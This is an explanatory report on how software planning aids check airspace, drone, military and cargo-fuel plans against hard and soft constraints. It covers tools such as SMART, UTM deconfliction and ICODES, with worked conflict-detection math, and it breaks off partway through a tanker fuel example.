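# Safety constraints for AI assistants in airspace and mission planning

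## What planning aids do and who acts on their output

A planning aid is software that makes predictions, checks plans or proposes them, and leaves a person to decide whether to act on its output. Airlines, air traffic services, drone companies and armed forces use planning aids for jobs such as spotting a crowded hour at an airport, routing a flight around a storm and loading a cargo aircraft. The person's authority and the time they have to decide depend on which part of the system the aid serves.

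A prominent current example is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a tool used by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control. The FAA began limited operations with SMART in September 2026. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that the agency announced in November that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route control centres. The software uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. FAA specialists in Washington study the forecasts and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace. Managers at those facilities decide whether to act.

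### Three layers that keep aircraft apart

The standard scheme for preventing collisions has three layers of safeguards, none of which is sufficient alone. It comes from the *ATM Operational Concept Document*, a long-range vision of air traffic management (ATM) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

Strategic deconfliction comes first and means removing conflicts from plans, usually before take-off. ICAO's version includes designing airspace, balancing demand against capacity and ordering traffic into smooth flows. "Strategic" here means only "in advance of tactical". No fixed hour separates the two, and on a long flight some strategic changes come after departure. The work happens anywhere from months to hours ahead. For airliners, the decisions are made by the airlines that set the schedules and by traffic managers, who handle whole flows of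 flights where a controller handles individual aircraft.

Under uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM), each small-drone operator declares an operational intent, which lists the blocks of airspace a flight will occupy and their start and end times. Software checks for overlaps with other operators' declarations. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study of automated separation, explains that the operators resolve these overlaps themselves, often before departure.

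In tactical separation, controllers keep aircraft in flight apart by at least a separation minimum, the smallest horizontal or vertical distance allowed between two aircraft. In much en route airspace, that is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. ICAO describes the work as a loop in which the controller detects a conflict from current positions and predicted paths, devises a solution, communicates it, and monitors whether the aircraft carry it out. Any new path must also be checked for conflicts. A conflict probe on the controller's display typically covers up to about the next 20 minutes, while a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are or soon will be too close, covers only the next minute or two.

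ICAO calls whoever is responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of hazards the "separator", and wants it to be clear who that is before the need arises. The role can be split, so that a pilot is responsible for avoiding terrain and weather while a controller is responsible for separation from other traffic. The controller is normally the separator for flights under instrument rules and, as Wing and colleagues note, remains accountable even when the technology fails. Pilots flying under visual rules mostly have to "see and avoid" each other and judge for themselves what distance counts as "well clear".

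When separation has failed, the last automatic defence is the collision avoidance system on board the aircraft. Airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. *How TCAS Works*, an old briefing slide from the Federation of American Scientists' archive, gives a warning time of 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, which points out an intruder, and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot decides whether to comply, but guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes calls for an immediate response and warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

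Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded* reproduces the FAA's rule that, once such a manoeuvre begins, the controller need not provide standard separation until the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude and course, the controller has issued new instructions, or the crew reports that the manoeuvre is over.

ICAO does not allow designers to count collision avoidance systems such as TCAS when calculating whether separation is safe enough. By the same logic, nobody could justify a planning aid that produced more close encounters by arguing that TCAS would prevent collisions. In its comments on ICAO's scheme, IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cautioned that designers need to respect the differences between the scheme's layers.

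In a US-led military operation, an airspace control authority, usually the senior air commander, assigns altitudes, routes and times to aircraft, drones and artillery in an order issued before flights begin. Once aircraft are airborne, battle managers direct them from a ground station or a radar aircraft, and pilots still have to avoid any hazards they meet. These decision-makers weigh risks that civil controllers don't face, such as flying a route that is clear of other aircraft but within range of an enemy missile.

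Automation has reached the layers unevenly. Wing and colleagues observe that UTM mostly automates the strategic layer, for small drones in largely segregated airspace, and that detect-and-avoid systems, which use sensors in place of a pilot's eyes, cover the last moments before a potential collision. The tactical layer lies between the two. In July 2025 they found no regulatory basis for authorising an operator to rely on software as the means of separation. Software in the tactical layer can advise, but a controller or pilot still has to separate the aircraft.

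### Three things called a "conflict"

According to UPI's *FAA accepting bids for AI system to assist air traffic controllers* (2026), US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April 2026 that SMART would give controllers more time to prevent conflicts. Instead of learning of a problem 15 minutes ahead, a controller would get a notice to change one aircraft's path slightly and could clear up the problem 90 minutes to two hours "before the conflict even happens". This sounds like tactical separation done further in advance.

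Four days later Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, told reporters at a government event that the same software was "about preplanning, not about somehow separating airplanes" (FLYING, *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, 2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, likewise describes a "planning layer" alongside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

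Much of the confusion comes from the word "conflict", which people in aviation use for three different things.

"Conflict" can mean a clash between schedules, or between demand and capacity, as when 40 flights are due to land in an hour at an airport that can take 32. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford used the word this way in FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the announcement of the SMART contract, when he referred to "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that staff handle every day. Quartz (2026) reported that on another occasion that April, Secretary Duffy described software that would flag conflicts up to 45 days out. He must also have meant this kind of conflict, because nobody can know that far ahead that two particular aircraft will pass too close.

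Controllers use "conflict" to mean a predicted breach of a separation minimum, and this report does the same unless the word is qualified. A breach that actually happens is a loss of separation.

People also use the word for a plan that breaks a rule, such as a route through a closed firing range or a roster that keeps a crew on duty past the legal limit, even when no other aircraft is nearby. "Violation" is a clearer term for this. Overlapping drone intents don't fit neatly into either of the last two senses, because two declared blocks can overlap and break the planning rule even though the drones inside them would never have come close.

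At Duffy's two hours, software can forecast that a stretch of sky will be crowded, but it cannot predict with much confidence that two particular aircraft will pass within five miles of each other. If the wind forecast is wrong by 10 knots along a flight's path, the aircraft will be about 20 nautical miles from its predicted position after two hours, four times the usual en route separation minimum. A departure five minutes late adds another 40 miles or so at airliner speeds. Over 20 minutes, the same wind error amounts to little more than three miles, which is why a conflict probe can still be useful at that range.

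The union's description also fits the procedure the FAA later adopted, which sends recommendations to local managers. Duffy had suggested that they would go straight to a controller. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence, which won the SMART contract in June, and Thales, a rival bidder, had already said, like the union, that the project would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions.

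The planning layer still affects safety. Bedford argued at the April event that today's practice "adds risk" by putting so many aircraft in the same lanes, and spreading them out should leave controllers with fewer conflicts to resolve. But a forecast that wrongly shows spare room in a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles, could lead to more traffic there than they can comfortably manage.

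### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that no acceptable plan may break. For example, a route may not cross an active firing range, however much fuel the shortcut would save. A soft constraint is a preference that a plan may violate at a stated cost. For example, a flight should arrive on time, but the planner may accept a delay at a cost of, say, $100 a minute.

The distinction determines what a planning aid may trade away. Two aircraft too many in a sector for ten minutes will make a controller busier, but a traffic manager might reasonably accept that to avoid a long delay elsewhere. Where the minimum separation between aircraft is five miles, no one may accept four to reduce a delay.

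### Four kinds of aid

Planning aids differ in how they work, and so in how they go wrong.

A predictor uses the current situation, filed plans and weather to forecast what will happen next. The controller's conflict probe does this for pairs of aircraft, and SMART does it for flows of traffic. A predictor can miss a problem or forecast one that never occurs, and its errors grow with the look-ahead time.

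A rule checker tests a finished plan against written rules. UTM software checks whether a new operational intent overlaps an existing one. ICODES, the US military's load-planning software, checks a cargo layout against limits on weight, balance and hazardous materials. A checker can apply its rules correctly and still pass a dangerous plan if an important rule is missing or the cargo weight in the database is wrong.

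An optimiser searches through possible plans for the cheapest one that keeps the hard constraints. In symbols, it looks for the plan *x* that minimises

C(x) + w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …

where C is the direct cost, each v measures how far the plan departs from one preference, and each w is the price of that departure. Plans that break a hard constraint are out of the search altogether.

Suppose a dispatcher, the airline employee who plans flights and follows them from the ground, has three routes to choose from. Route A costs $4,000 but crosses an active firing range, so it can't be used. Route B costs $4,600 and arrives on time. Route C costs $4,200 and arrives five minutes late. If delay is priced at $100 a minute, C comes to $4,700 and the software picks B. At $50 a minute, C comes to $4,450 and the software picks C. The software uses the same method both times, and its choice changes because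 a person set a different price for delay.

Air Space Intelligence's Flyways, which suggests routes to dispatchers, belongs to this family. Daleo's *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management* reports the company's claim that Flyways already manages more than 40 percent of US air traffic. "Manages" overstates the software's role, since dispatchers can decline its suggestions. It is also unclear how far success with airlines carries over to a national system, a doubt sceptics raise in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

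The newest kind of planning aid is a language model that drafts plans. It learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, which lets it turn a commander's written order into a course of action, meaning one proposed way to carry out a military task, with its aircraft, routes, timing and resources. It can handle loosely worded requests that an optimiser cannot. But its training directly rewards only plausible text, and a fluent draft can send a tanker to a rendezvous without enough fuel to get home. Unless developers attach a separate checker, a person has to find the mistake. In 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned a prototype called Thunderforge to bring such models to the planning staffs of military commands.

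Products often combine these methods. SMART forecasts congestion and recommends changes. The US Air Force has run trials in which battle managers worked with software that generates courses of action.

| System | Kind of aid | Status in late 2026 | Who can reject its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (FAA) | Predictor that also recommends changes | Deployed; rollout continuing | Local traffic manager |
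| Controllers' conflict probes | Predictor | Deployed | Controller |
| Flyways (Air Space Intelligence) | Optimiser | Deployed at airlines | Dispatcher |
| UTM deconfliction services | Rule checker | Limited deployment, including the Dallas area since 2024 | Drone operator, who chooses how to replan |
| ICODES (US military cargo) | Rule checker | Deployed | Load planner or the aircraft's loadmaster |
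| Course-of-action generators (US Air Force) | Varies by developer | In trial | Battle manager |
| Thunderforge (US military commands) | Language model with other tools | Prototype, begun in 2025 | Command planning staff |

### Relying too much or too little

The last column of the table records a formal power, which people use to varying degrees. A traffic manager who has two hours can call a neighbouring facility to ask whether a forecast looks right, but a battle manager who has one minute to choose among ten courses of action may do little more than pick the top one.

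Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, or taking the lack of an alert to mean there is no problem when there is one. A traffic manager overrelies on an aid when they approve a suggested reroute without noticing that the storm has moved across the new path. A controller does so when they stop scanning a part of the display because no alert has sounded there.

Underreliance, the opposite error, is rejecting or ignoring an aid's output when it is right. After three congestion warnings in a week with no congestion, a manager may dismiss the fourth and then have to hold twenty aircraft in the air when congestion does occur.

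## Writing airspace rules so that a machine can check them

A controller can apply the usual en route separation minima, five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, by looking at a display. To turn the same rule into code, a programmer first has to decide details it doesn't specify, such as how far ahead to look and what path to assume for each aircraft.

The word "or" needs care too. Two aircraft may cross directly over each other if 1,000 feet separate them, so a breach occurs only when both distances are too small at the same moment. With h(t) for the horizontal distance in nautical miles at time t, z(t) for the vertical distance in feet and T for the look-ahead time, the rule becomes

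h(t) ≥ 5 or z(t) ≥ 1,000, for every t from 0 to T

The minimum separation also varies. Three miles is common near airports, and controllers leave extra room behind heavy aircraft because of wake turbulence. The software therefore has to look up the right minimum for each pair of aircraft before it checks the distance between them.

### Predicting the closest approach

The simplest method assumes that both aircraft hold their course and speed. Let s be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After time t, B will be at s + vt relative to A, and the square of the distance between them will be

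s·s + 2t(s·v) + t²(v·v)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two east–west components, multiply the two north–south components, and add the results. Plotted against time, the expression makes a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the time to closest approach:

t = −(s·v)/(v·v)

A negative answer means the aircraft are already moving apart. If v is zero, they are flying at the same speed in the same direction and the distance between them never changes, so the program has to skip the formula to avoid dividing by zero.

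Suppose A is flying east at 480 knots. B is 40 miles east and 36 miles south of A, at the same level, and flying north at 450 knots. With east written first and north second, the calculation runs:

- s = (40, −36)
- v = (0, 450) − (480, 0) = (−480, 450)
- s·v = −19,200 − 16,200 = −35,400
- v·v = 230,400 + 202,500 = 432,900
- t = 35,400 ÷ 432,900 = 0.0818 hours, or 4.9 minutes

By then B is about 0.7 miles east and 0.8 miles north of A, or 1.1 miles away. That is well below the five-mile minimum, so the software reports a conflict.

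The controller also needs to know when separation will be lost, which happens before the closest approach. Setting the squared distance equal to 25 and solving for t gives about 4.5 and 5.4 minutes. Between those times, the aircraft are within five miles of each other for less than a minute. They are still 54 miles apart when the software makes the prediction, and the display may look normal.

Height adds a second time window. Suppose A is level at 35,000 feet and B is climbing through 31,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. B will be within 1,000 feet of A's altitude between 2 and 3.3 minutes from now. That window closes more than a minute before the horizontal one opens, so there is no conflict. If B climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, the vertical window runs from 3 to 5 minutes and overlaps the horizontal one for half a minute. The rate of climb depends partly on the aircraft's weight and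 how the crew fly it, and software on the ground often has to guess both.

Real aircraft turn and change speed, so a program can cut each predicted path into short straight pieces and run the test on every pair of pieces that overlap in time. It also has to cover every pair of aircraft, which means 190 pairs for 20 aircraft and 79,800 for 400. Computers can easily check this many. Researchers have proved some detection algorithms correct for the paths they assume, but these proofs don't guarantee that the aircraft will follow those paths.

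A controller's conflict probe typically predicts paths from flight plans and the clearances that controllers have entered. A conflict alert looks much less far ahead and mostly extends the aircraft's current motion. If a controller tells a pilot by radio to turn and doesn't enter the new heading, the probe keeps testing the old route. The alert picks up the turn from surveillance data, but it may warn about a climb that the pilot is about to stop at a safe level.

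### Prediction error and buffers

A 10-knot mistake in the wind causes a 20-mile error over two hours, but some of that error changes only when two aircraft meet, not how far apart they pass. The table uses the encounter above but assumes that a headwind missing from the forecast slows A to 470 knots. In every row the software predicts that the pair will pass 1.1 miles apart, with the prediction made earlier in each successive row.

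| Minutes before predicted closest approach | Error in A's position (nautical miles) | Actual closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 120 | 20 | 14.9 |

Up to 20 minutes ahead, the software correctly predicts that the aircraft will lose separation, although it gets the distance between them wrong. An hour ahead, it predicts a conflict between aircraft that will pass eight miles apart, so a controller who moved one of them would have done so unnecessarily. The same error can also hide a conflict by making two aircraft on course to pass a mile apart look well separated.

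Traffic planners can tolerate much larger errors because they need to count flights rather than locate each one precisely. At 480 knots, an aircraft flies 20 miles in two and a half minutes. If a manager wants to know how many aircraft will enter a sector between 3:00 and 3:15, a 20-mile error matters only for flights due within two and a half minutes of either end of the period. Some of those will arrive early and others late, so the count may barely change. But errors that affect every flight in the same direction, such as those caused by a front moving faster than forecast, don't cancel and can make the whole count wrong.

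Designers of conflict probes allow for prediction error by adding a buffer, so that the software alerts when the predicted distance is below, say, eight miles instead of five. A larger buffer reduces missed conflicts but increases false alerts. Suppose that at some look-ahead time the error in the predicted miss distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three miles. With no buffer, the software will miss 37 percent of the pairs that will pass four miles apart and raise a false alert for 9 percent of the pairs that will pass nine miles apart. With a three-mile buffer, it will miss 9 percent of the first group and raise a false alert for 37 percent of the second. A five-mile buffer cuts the misses to 2 percent but increases false alerts to 63 percent.

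Most pairs of aircraft are in no danger, so false alerts are more of a burden than they appear from the percentages. If ten pairs pass at nine miles for every one that passes at four, the three-mile buffer produces about four false alerts for each conflict it catches. Better wind forecasts and more accurate flight data reduce both false alerts and missed conflicts, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

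### How drone operators check each other's plans

Closest-approach calculations are hard to apply to small drones, which hover, double back and react to gusts. Before take-off, there is also no current position or speed to project forward. The most widely used method for small drones instead compares reserved blocks of airspace. Its technical rules are in F3548-21, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*, which the standards body ASTM approved in December 2021. A UAS service supplier is a company or system that provides planning and traffic services to drone operators. This version of the standard covers only strategic matters but leaves open the possibility of adding some tactical ones later.

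The standard calls each block in an operational intent a volume. A volume has an outline on the ground, which is a circle or a polygon, a lower and an upper altitude, and a start and an end time. Two volumes conflict if they overlap in all of these at once. For the times, the test is

start₁ < end₂ and start₂ < end₁

The altitude test has the same form, with floors and ceilings in place of starts and ends. The software also checks whether the two outlines intersect.

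Suppose one operator has reserved a block of airspace between 200 and 300 feet from 10:00 to 10:06. A second operator wants a block that crosses it on the map, between 250 and 350 feet, from 10:05 to 10:12. The blocks share 50 feet of height and one minute of time, so they conflict. If the second flight starts at 10:07 or stays above 300 feet, the blocks no longer conflict.

This test contains no separation minimum and no forecast of where either drone will be at a given second. The operator allows for both when choosing the size of the volume. Drones rarely stray outside large volumes, but these block airspace that others could have used and cause more needless conflicts. Smaller volumes make room for more flights, though the wind will blow more drones out of them. Setting the buffer on a conflict probe involves the same tradeoff, but here each operator makes the choice separately.

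### Finding the other plans

The overlap test is only useful if the software has every relevant plan to compare, and competing companies hold those plans on their own computers. The companies chose a shared directory, the Discovery and Synchronization Service, over one central database. Rios (2024) describes the service for NASA in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*. It divides the map into grid cells and records which flights touch each cell and how to reach the companies that manage them. The volumes stay with those companies, partly to protect the privacy of operators and their customers, according to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the documentation for an open-source version.

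A new plan goes through four steps:

1. The service supplier sends the directory the area and times of the proposed flight and gets back a list of other flights that might be relevant.
2. It contacts the suppliers that manage those flights and fetches the exact volumes.
3. It runs the overlap test and, if there is a conflict, the operator changes the plan.
4. It registers the plan with the directory, attaching the current version number of every relevant flight.

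The version numbers handle cases where two companies check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both plan a flight through it. The first to register succeeds. The second company's list lacks the first flight's number, so the directory refuses the registration, and the company has to fetch the new plan and check again. An operator who changes a plan gets a new version number, so other companies must look at the change before they register anything that might overlap it.

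The list of version numbers proves that a supplier had access to the latest plans, but not that it ran the overlap test correctly, because the directory never receives the detailed volumes. The scheme therefore depends on every supplier's software working correctly, so regulators or the industry have to test each supplier's software. InterUSS publishes automated tests for this purpose, including some that try to alter flight records with the wrong credentials.

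Several organisations can each run a synchronised copy of the directory, so a query to any copy should return the same answer. Rios says this arrangement came partly from a wish to avoid having to "pick a winner" as host. Linking two separate directories would be harder. Rios compares it to two prisoners playing chess from different cells, calling out their moves and each keeping their own board.

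If a company's computers fail while its drones are in the air, other suppliers can still see from the directory that a flight exists, but they can't fetch its volumes. FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) found that the ASTM standard should support strategic deconfliction among several suppliers, but listed the handling of supplier availability as a gap still to fill. Another gap was aggregate conformance monitoring, or tracking how reliably all of an operator's flights stay inside their declared volumes. Without it, nobody would have the data to show that a company keeps declaring volumes that are too small.

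The method has since moved into commercial use. Unmanned Airspace (2026) reports that the FAA's evaluation programme for drone traffic services had 17 service providers and operators by January 2026. The delivery companies Wing and Flytrex say that near Dallas they exchange flight plans under the standard and adjust them automatically, without their staff calling each other.

### Priority and drones that leave their volumes

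When two flights have equal priority, the one that registers first keeps its airspace. This would be a poor rule for a drone carrying a defibrillator, so the standard lets some flights outrank others. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft software plan for the drone company DroneUp, shows how US operators were preparing to apply this. Operators sharing airspace had to support two priority levels by March 2026. Anyone who wants to use the high level has to justify it to a joint committee, and may then plan routes through airspace held by low-priority flights, including flights already in the air.

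The low-priority flight isn't cancelled automatically. Its operator gets a notice of the conflict, which has to arrive within a set time in 95 percent of cases, and the remote pilot keeps control of the drone. Both operators then know that their plans overlap, but the strategic layer no longer guarantees that their drones will stay apart.

Under the requirements that Lamprecht quotes, a supplier changing the plan of a drone in flight must first check that the new plan doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one, "unless the conflict already existed" when the change began. Without this exception, which is easy to overlook, a drone caught in a conflict could be unable to register a new plan that reduced the overlap without removing it.

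Each plan in the system has one of four states. It is "accepted" when the operator has reserved the airspace and "activated" when the flight is using it. If the drone strays outside its volumes but should be able to return, the plan becomes "nonconforming". If the drone can't return to the plan, for example because a motor has failed, the plan becomes "contingent" and can only end.

In the last two states, the supplier may update the plan without attaching other flights' version numbers. Refusing to record new volumes for a drone drifting in a strong wind would not stop the drift, and it would leave other operators less well informed. The supplier can add volumes showing where the drone might now fly, and nearby suppliers can request its position and speed. From then on, other aircraft need to stay clear of the drone, which may depend on remote pilots or on avoidance equipment aboard the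 other drones.

ASTM is revising the standard and lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the topics, along with more freedom to permit overlaps where regulators allow them. NASA's earlier trials, described in *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4*, allowed operators in some cases to agree to share a volume without replanning. Two survey drones working at opposite ends of a large block could do this safely, but a program that treats every overlap as a hard constraint would make one of them wait.

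### Drone rules in the United States and Europe

F3548 is a technical standard, and it binds an operator only where a regulator or an agreement requires compliance. In August 2025 the US FAA proposed two sets of regulations. Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, which currently need a waiver or exemption. Part 146 would cover the companies that supply data services such as strategic deconfliction. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* that these companies would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service.

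Neither part was in force at the start of December 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that White House reviewers had held the final Part 108 rule since July 10. By law, the FAA had to issue it by December 7.

The most disputed provision decides who gives way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. Under current small-drone rules, the drone always does. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the proposal for comment, explains that a Part 108 drone would have right of way by default, with four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if the other aircraft

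- is broadcasting its position electronically,
- is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports,
- is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or
- is over an area in the highest category of population density.

The rule is a list of conditions joined by "or". A computer can check the airspace class and the population category against a map. The third condition is harder to check because the software must detect when a landing begins. A helicopter descending three miles from a heliport may be about to land or inspecting a power line.

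Under the first condition, a drone has to yield to any aircraft that is broadcasting, since it can detect it. If the aircraft isn't broadcasting, its pilot has to yield, which means spotting a small drone by eye from a moving cockpit. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could yield in practice, and some objected that rules that varied by area would confuse pilots.

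Europe's U-space framework, set out in EU Regulation 2021/664, has been in force since January 2023. It applies only in airspace that a member state designates, and the first designations came slowly. Within that airspace, a drone operator must obtain a flight authorisation from a certified service provider, which checks the plan against others already authorised. Emergency and other special flights have priority, and otherwise authorisation is first come, first served. According to ASTM, U-space guidance lists F3548 as a possible means of compliance, but a comparison with the European regulation found gaps in the standard that the revision is meant to close.

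The two systems differ over crewed aircraft. In U-space airspace without an air traffic control service, European rules require crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically visible. The FAA considered requiring broadcast equipment on crewed aircraft below 500 feet but left it out of the proposal because of the cost and burden to their owners. The European approach is simpler for a machine to check, but it puts more of the cost of accommodating drone traffic on people who don't fly drones.

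### Military airspace orders

Military planners use blocks of airspace too, but with more kinds of blocks and users. The basic unit is the airspace coordinating measure, which is a volume, route or boundary with a stated purpose, altitudes, times and usually a controlling agency. Staff collect these measures in an airspace control order. In a large operation, they normally issue one each day alongside the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft, and amend it as needed. The airspace control order follows a fixed message format, so software can read the shapes and times directly.

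| Measure | What it marks | What a planner must know about entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted operations zone | Airspace set aside for one activity, such as a drone's orbit | Other aircraft need the controlling agency's permission |
| Minimum-risk route | A temporary corridor with the fewest known hazards for low-flying aircraft | Aircraft crossing the combat zone are encouraged to use it |
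| Air refuelling track | The path a tanker flies while waiting for and refuelling other aircraft | Its receivers are supposed to enter; others should stay clear |
| Coordinating altitude | A height that divides groups of users, often helicopters below and jets above | Aircraft crossing it need to coordinate first |

The overlap test for drones would handle the geometry of all four, but an overlap would mean something different each time. A fighter inside a refuelling track may belong there, while a cargo aircraft in the same place is a hazard. For each overlap, a checker therefore needs the aircraft's identity, its task, and any permission it has received. Some of this information may have been given only by radio.

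Closing whole blocks of airspace is especially wasteful for artillery fire. Suppose a battery fires shells that climb to 15,000 feet and spend a minute in the air. The simplest way to protect aircraft is to close everything between the guns and the target, up to 15,000 feet, for as long as the battery might fire. If that is half an hour, shells may be in the air for only a few minutes of that time. Aircraft that could have passed safely between salvos have to go around, and the battery may have to wait while staff confirm that the airspace is empty.

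In 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced a programme to speed this up. ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) was a joint effort with the US Army and Air Force. DARPA wanted software that could predict clashes between aircraft, drones and weapons fired from the ground, and suggest ways to avoid them during an operation. The programme also covered sensors to show what was in the airspace when an enemy was jamming communications, and a virtual laboratory for testing the software and sensors together.

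For the battery above, such software might propose holding a helicopter for 40 seconds or firing from another position, whereas a staff officer working from the day's order would close the whole block. The software's approach requires a detailed model of where each shell and aircraft will be, and errors can have severe consequences. A pilot who is a minute late would still be protected if the whole block were closed, but not if the plan relied on a 40-second gap.

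DARPA's public descriptions of ASTARTE deal mainly with its goals and design. There seem to be no published figures for how many conflicts the software caught, how many of its warnings were false, or how often officers accepted its suggestions. The programme is good evidence of what the US military wants to automate, but it does little to show that anyone has succeeded.

### What resists encoding

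Some rules are hard to program because of their exceptions. During air refuelling, two aircraft fly a few yards apart on purpose. US controllers can permit this under a procedure in which the military takes responsibility for separating its own aircraft. A checker without a record of that agreement will report a loss of separation for as long as the refuelling lasts. In an emergency, a pilot may break almost any rule of flight to the extent that safety requires. A programmer can add an "emergency" switch, but someone still has to decide that there is an emergency and tell the software.

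Visual separation is even harder for a machine to check. If a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it, a controller can often let the two pass much closer than the radar minimum. The pilot has no fixed distance to maintain, so the software has no number to test. It also can't tell whether the pilot is looking at the right aircraft. In January 2025, a US Army helicopter crew near Washington reported an airliner in sight and received approval for visual separation. The two aircraft collided, killing 67 people.

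Other traffic shares no data. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that gliders and balloons built without electrical systems need not broadcast their positions. The same is true of crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and away from the airspace where broadcasting is compulsory. These aircraft often fly below 500 feet, where small drones also fly. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect some of them, but the people GAO interviewed generally found these less effective than receiving a broadcast, and extra equipment adds weight to a small drone. The FAA also generally bars small drones from transmitting on the system that crewed aircraft use, so a helicopter pilot's traffic display normally won't pick them up through that system.

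A planner that finds no conflict has checked only the aircraft in its data. Software can make this clearer by reporting "no conflict with known traffic", but it can't calculate the distance to a glider missing from that data. Mid-air collisions between drones and crewed aircraft remain rare. US accident investigators told GAO that five of their 37 domestic drone investigations since 2006 involved one.

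Rules can also contradict each other. Suppose a national rule requires drones to stay below 400 feet above the ground, and a local rule requires them to stay at least 500 feet above a nature reserve. Software can establish that no altitude over the reserve satisfies both, and can identify the two rules that conflict. It can't determine from the rules alone which should take precedence. A programmer who resolves the conflict by making one rule a soft constraint is making a legal decision that belongs to the regulator.

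Ambiguous wording can make a rule hard to check. Lamprecht's draft requires the software to notify an operator, through a product called Mission Console, when a high-priority flight conflicts with one of their active flights. It later forbids any conflict alerts for active flights within Uncrew, DroneUp's software. The two requirements may be compatible if Mission Console counts as a separate product, but a programmer would have to ask whether it does.

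If the FAA keeps its proposed right-of-way rule, a similar puzzle will arise in the air. Drones flown within sight of their operators would still have to yield to every crewed aircraft, but Part 108 drones would not. The pilot of a helicopter without broadcast equipment could meet one of each in the same valley, have right of way over only one, and be unable to tell reliably by looking which one it was.

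## Logistics planning: loads, fuel and the data behind them

Even a route clear of other traffic is useless if the aircraft can't lift its load, reach its destination with fuel to spare or find somewhere to park. Most of these limits are numbers in a manual, so they are easier to program than a right-of-way rule. It is harder to make sure that the weights, fuel figures and passenger counts in the software are accurate.

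### Limits on loads, fuel, crews and airfields

| Subject | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Maximum weights for take-off, for landing and without fuel; strength of the cargo floor | Filling the aircraft |
| Balance | Centre of gravity between a forward and a rear limit | Keeping it towards the rear, which saves a little fuel |
| Dangerous goods | Minimum distance between goods that react together; no passenger flights for some items | Putting urgent cargo near the door |
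| Fuel | Legal reserve | Extra fuel for a likely delay |
| Air refuelling | Compatible equipment; enough fuel for the receivers and for the tanker's return | Meeting at the preferred time |
| Crew | Maximum duty hours, minimum rest | Fewer night flights |
| Airfield | Runway length and strength; number of parking spaces | Avoiding the busiest hours |

Balance depends on where the load sits as well as how much it weighs. The software multiplies each item's weight, w, by its distance, d, from a fixed reference point, and divides the sum by the total weight:

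centre of gravity = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

If the aircraft's centre of gravity is too far forward, the pilots may struggle to raise the nose, and if it is too far back, the aircraft may become unstable. Burning fuel moves the centre of gravity, so a checker has to calculate it for landing as well as take-off.

A US airline's domestic flight must leave with enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the weather requires one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. The rule applies to planning, so a crew may use the 45-minute reserve in flight if it has to.

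Parking can limit a whole operation. An airfield with four spaces and a three-hour turnaround can take at most 32 aircraft a day.

Some hard limits have exceptions. Under US rules, a captain and an airline can together extend a crew's duty by up to two hours when something unforeseen happens, and military authorities can waive some dangerous-goods rules in an urgent operation. A planning aid should enforce the limit until someone authorized to grant an exception records it.

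### A tanker plan that costs too little

Suppose six fighters each need 10,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker, 60,000 pounds in all. The tanker burns 10,000 pounds an hour, spends one hour on the refuelling track and must land with at least 12,000 pounds left. Either of two bases could send the tanker, but the nearer one has a short runway, so a tanker can't take off from there with full tanks.

| | Near base | Far base |
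|---|---|---|
| Fuel at take-off (pounds) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Total flying time (hours) | 3 | 5 |
| Fuel burned (pounds) | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Reserve (pounds) | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Fuel available to give away (pounds) | 58,000 | 88,000 |

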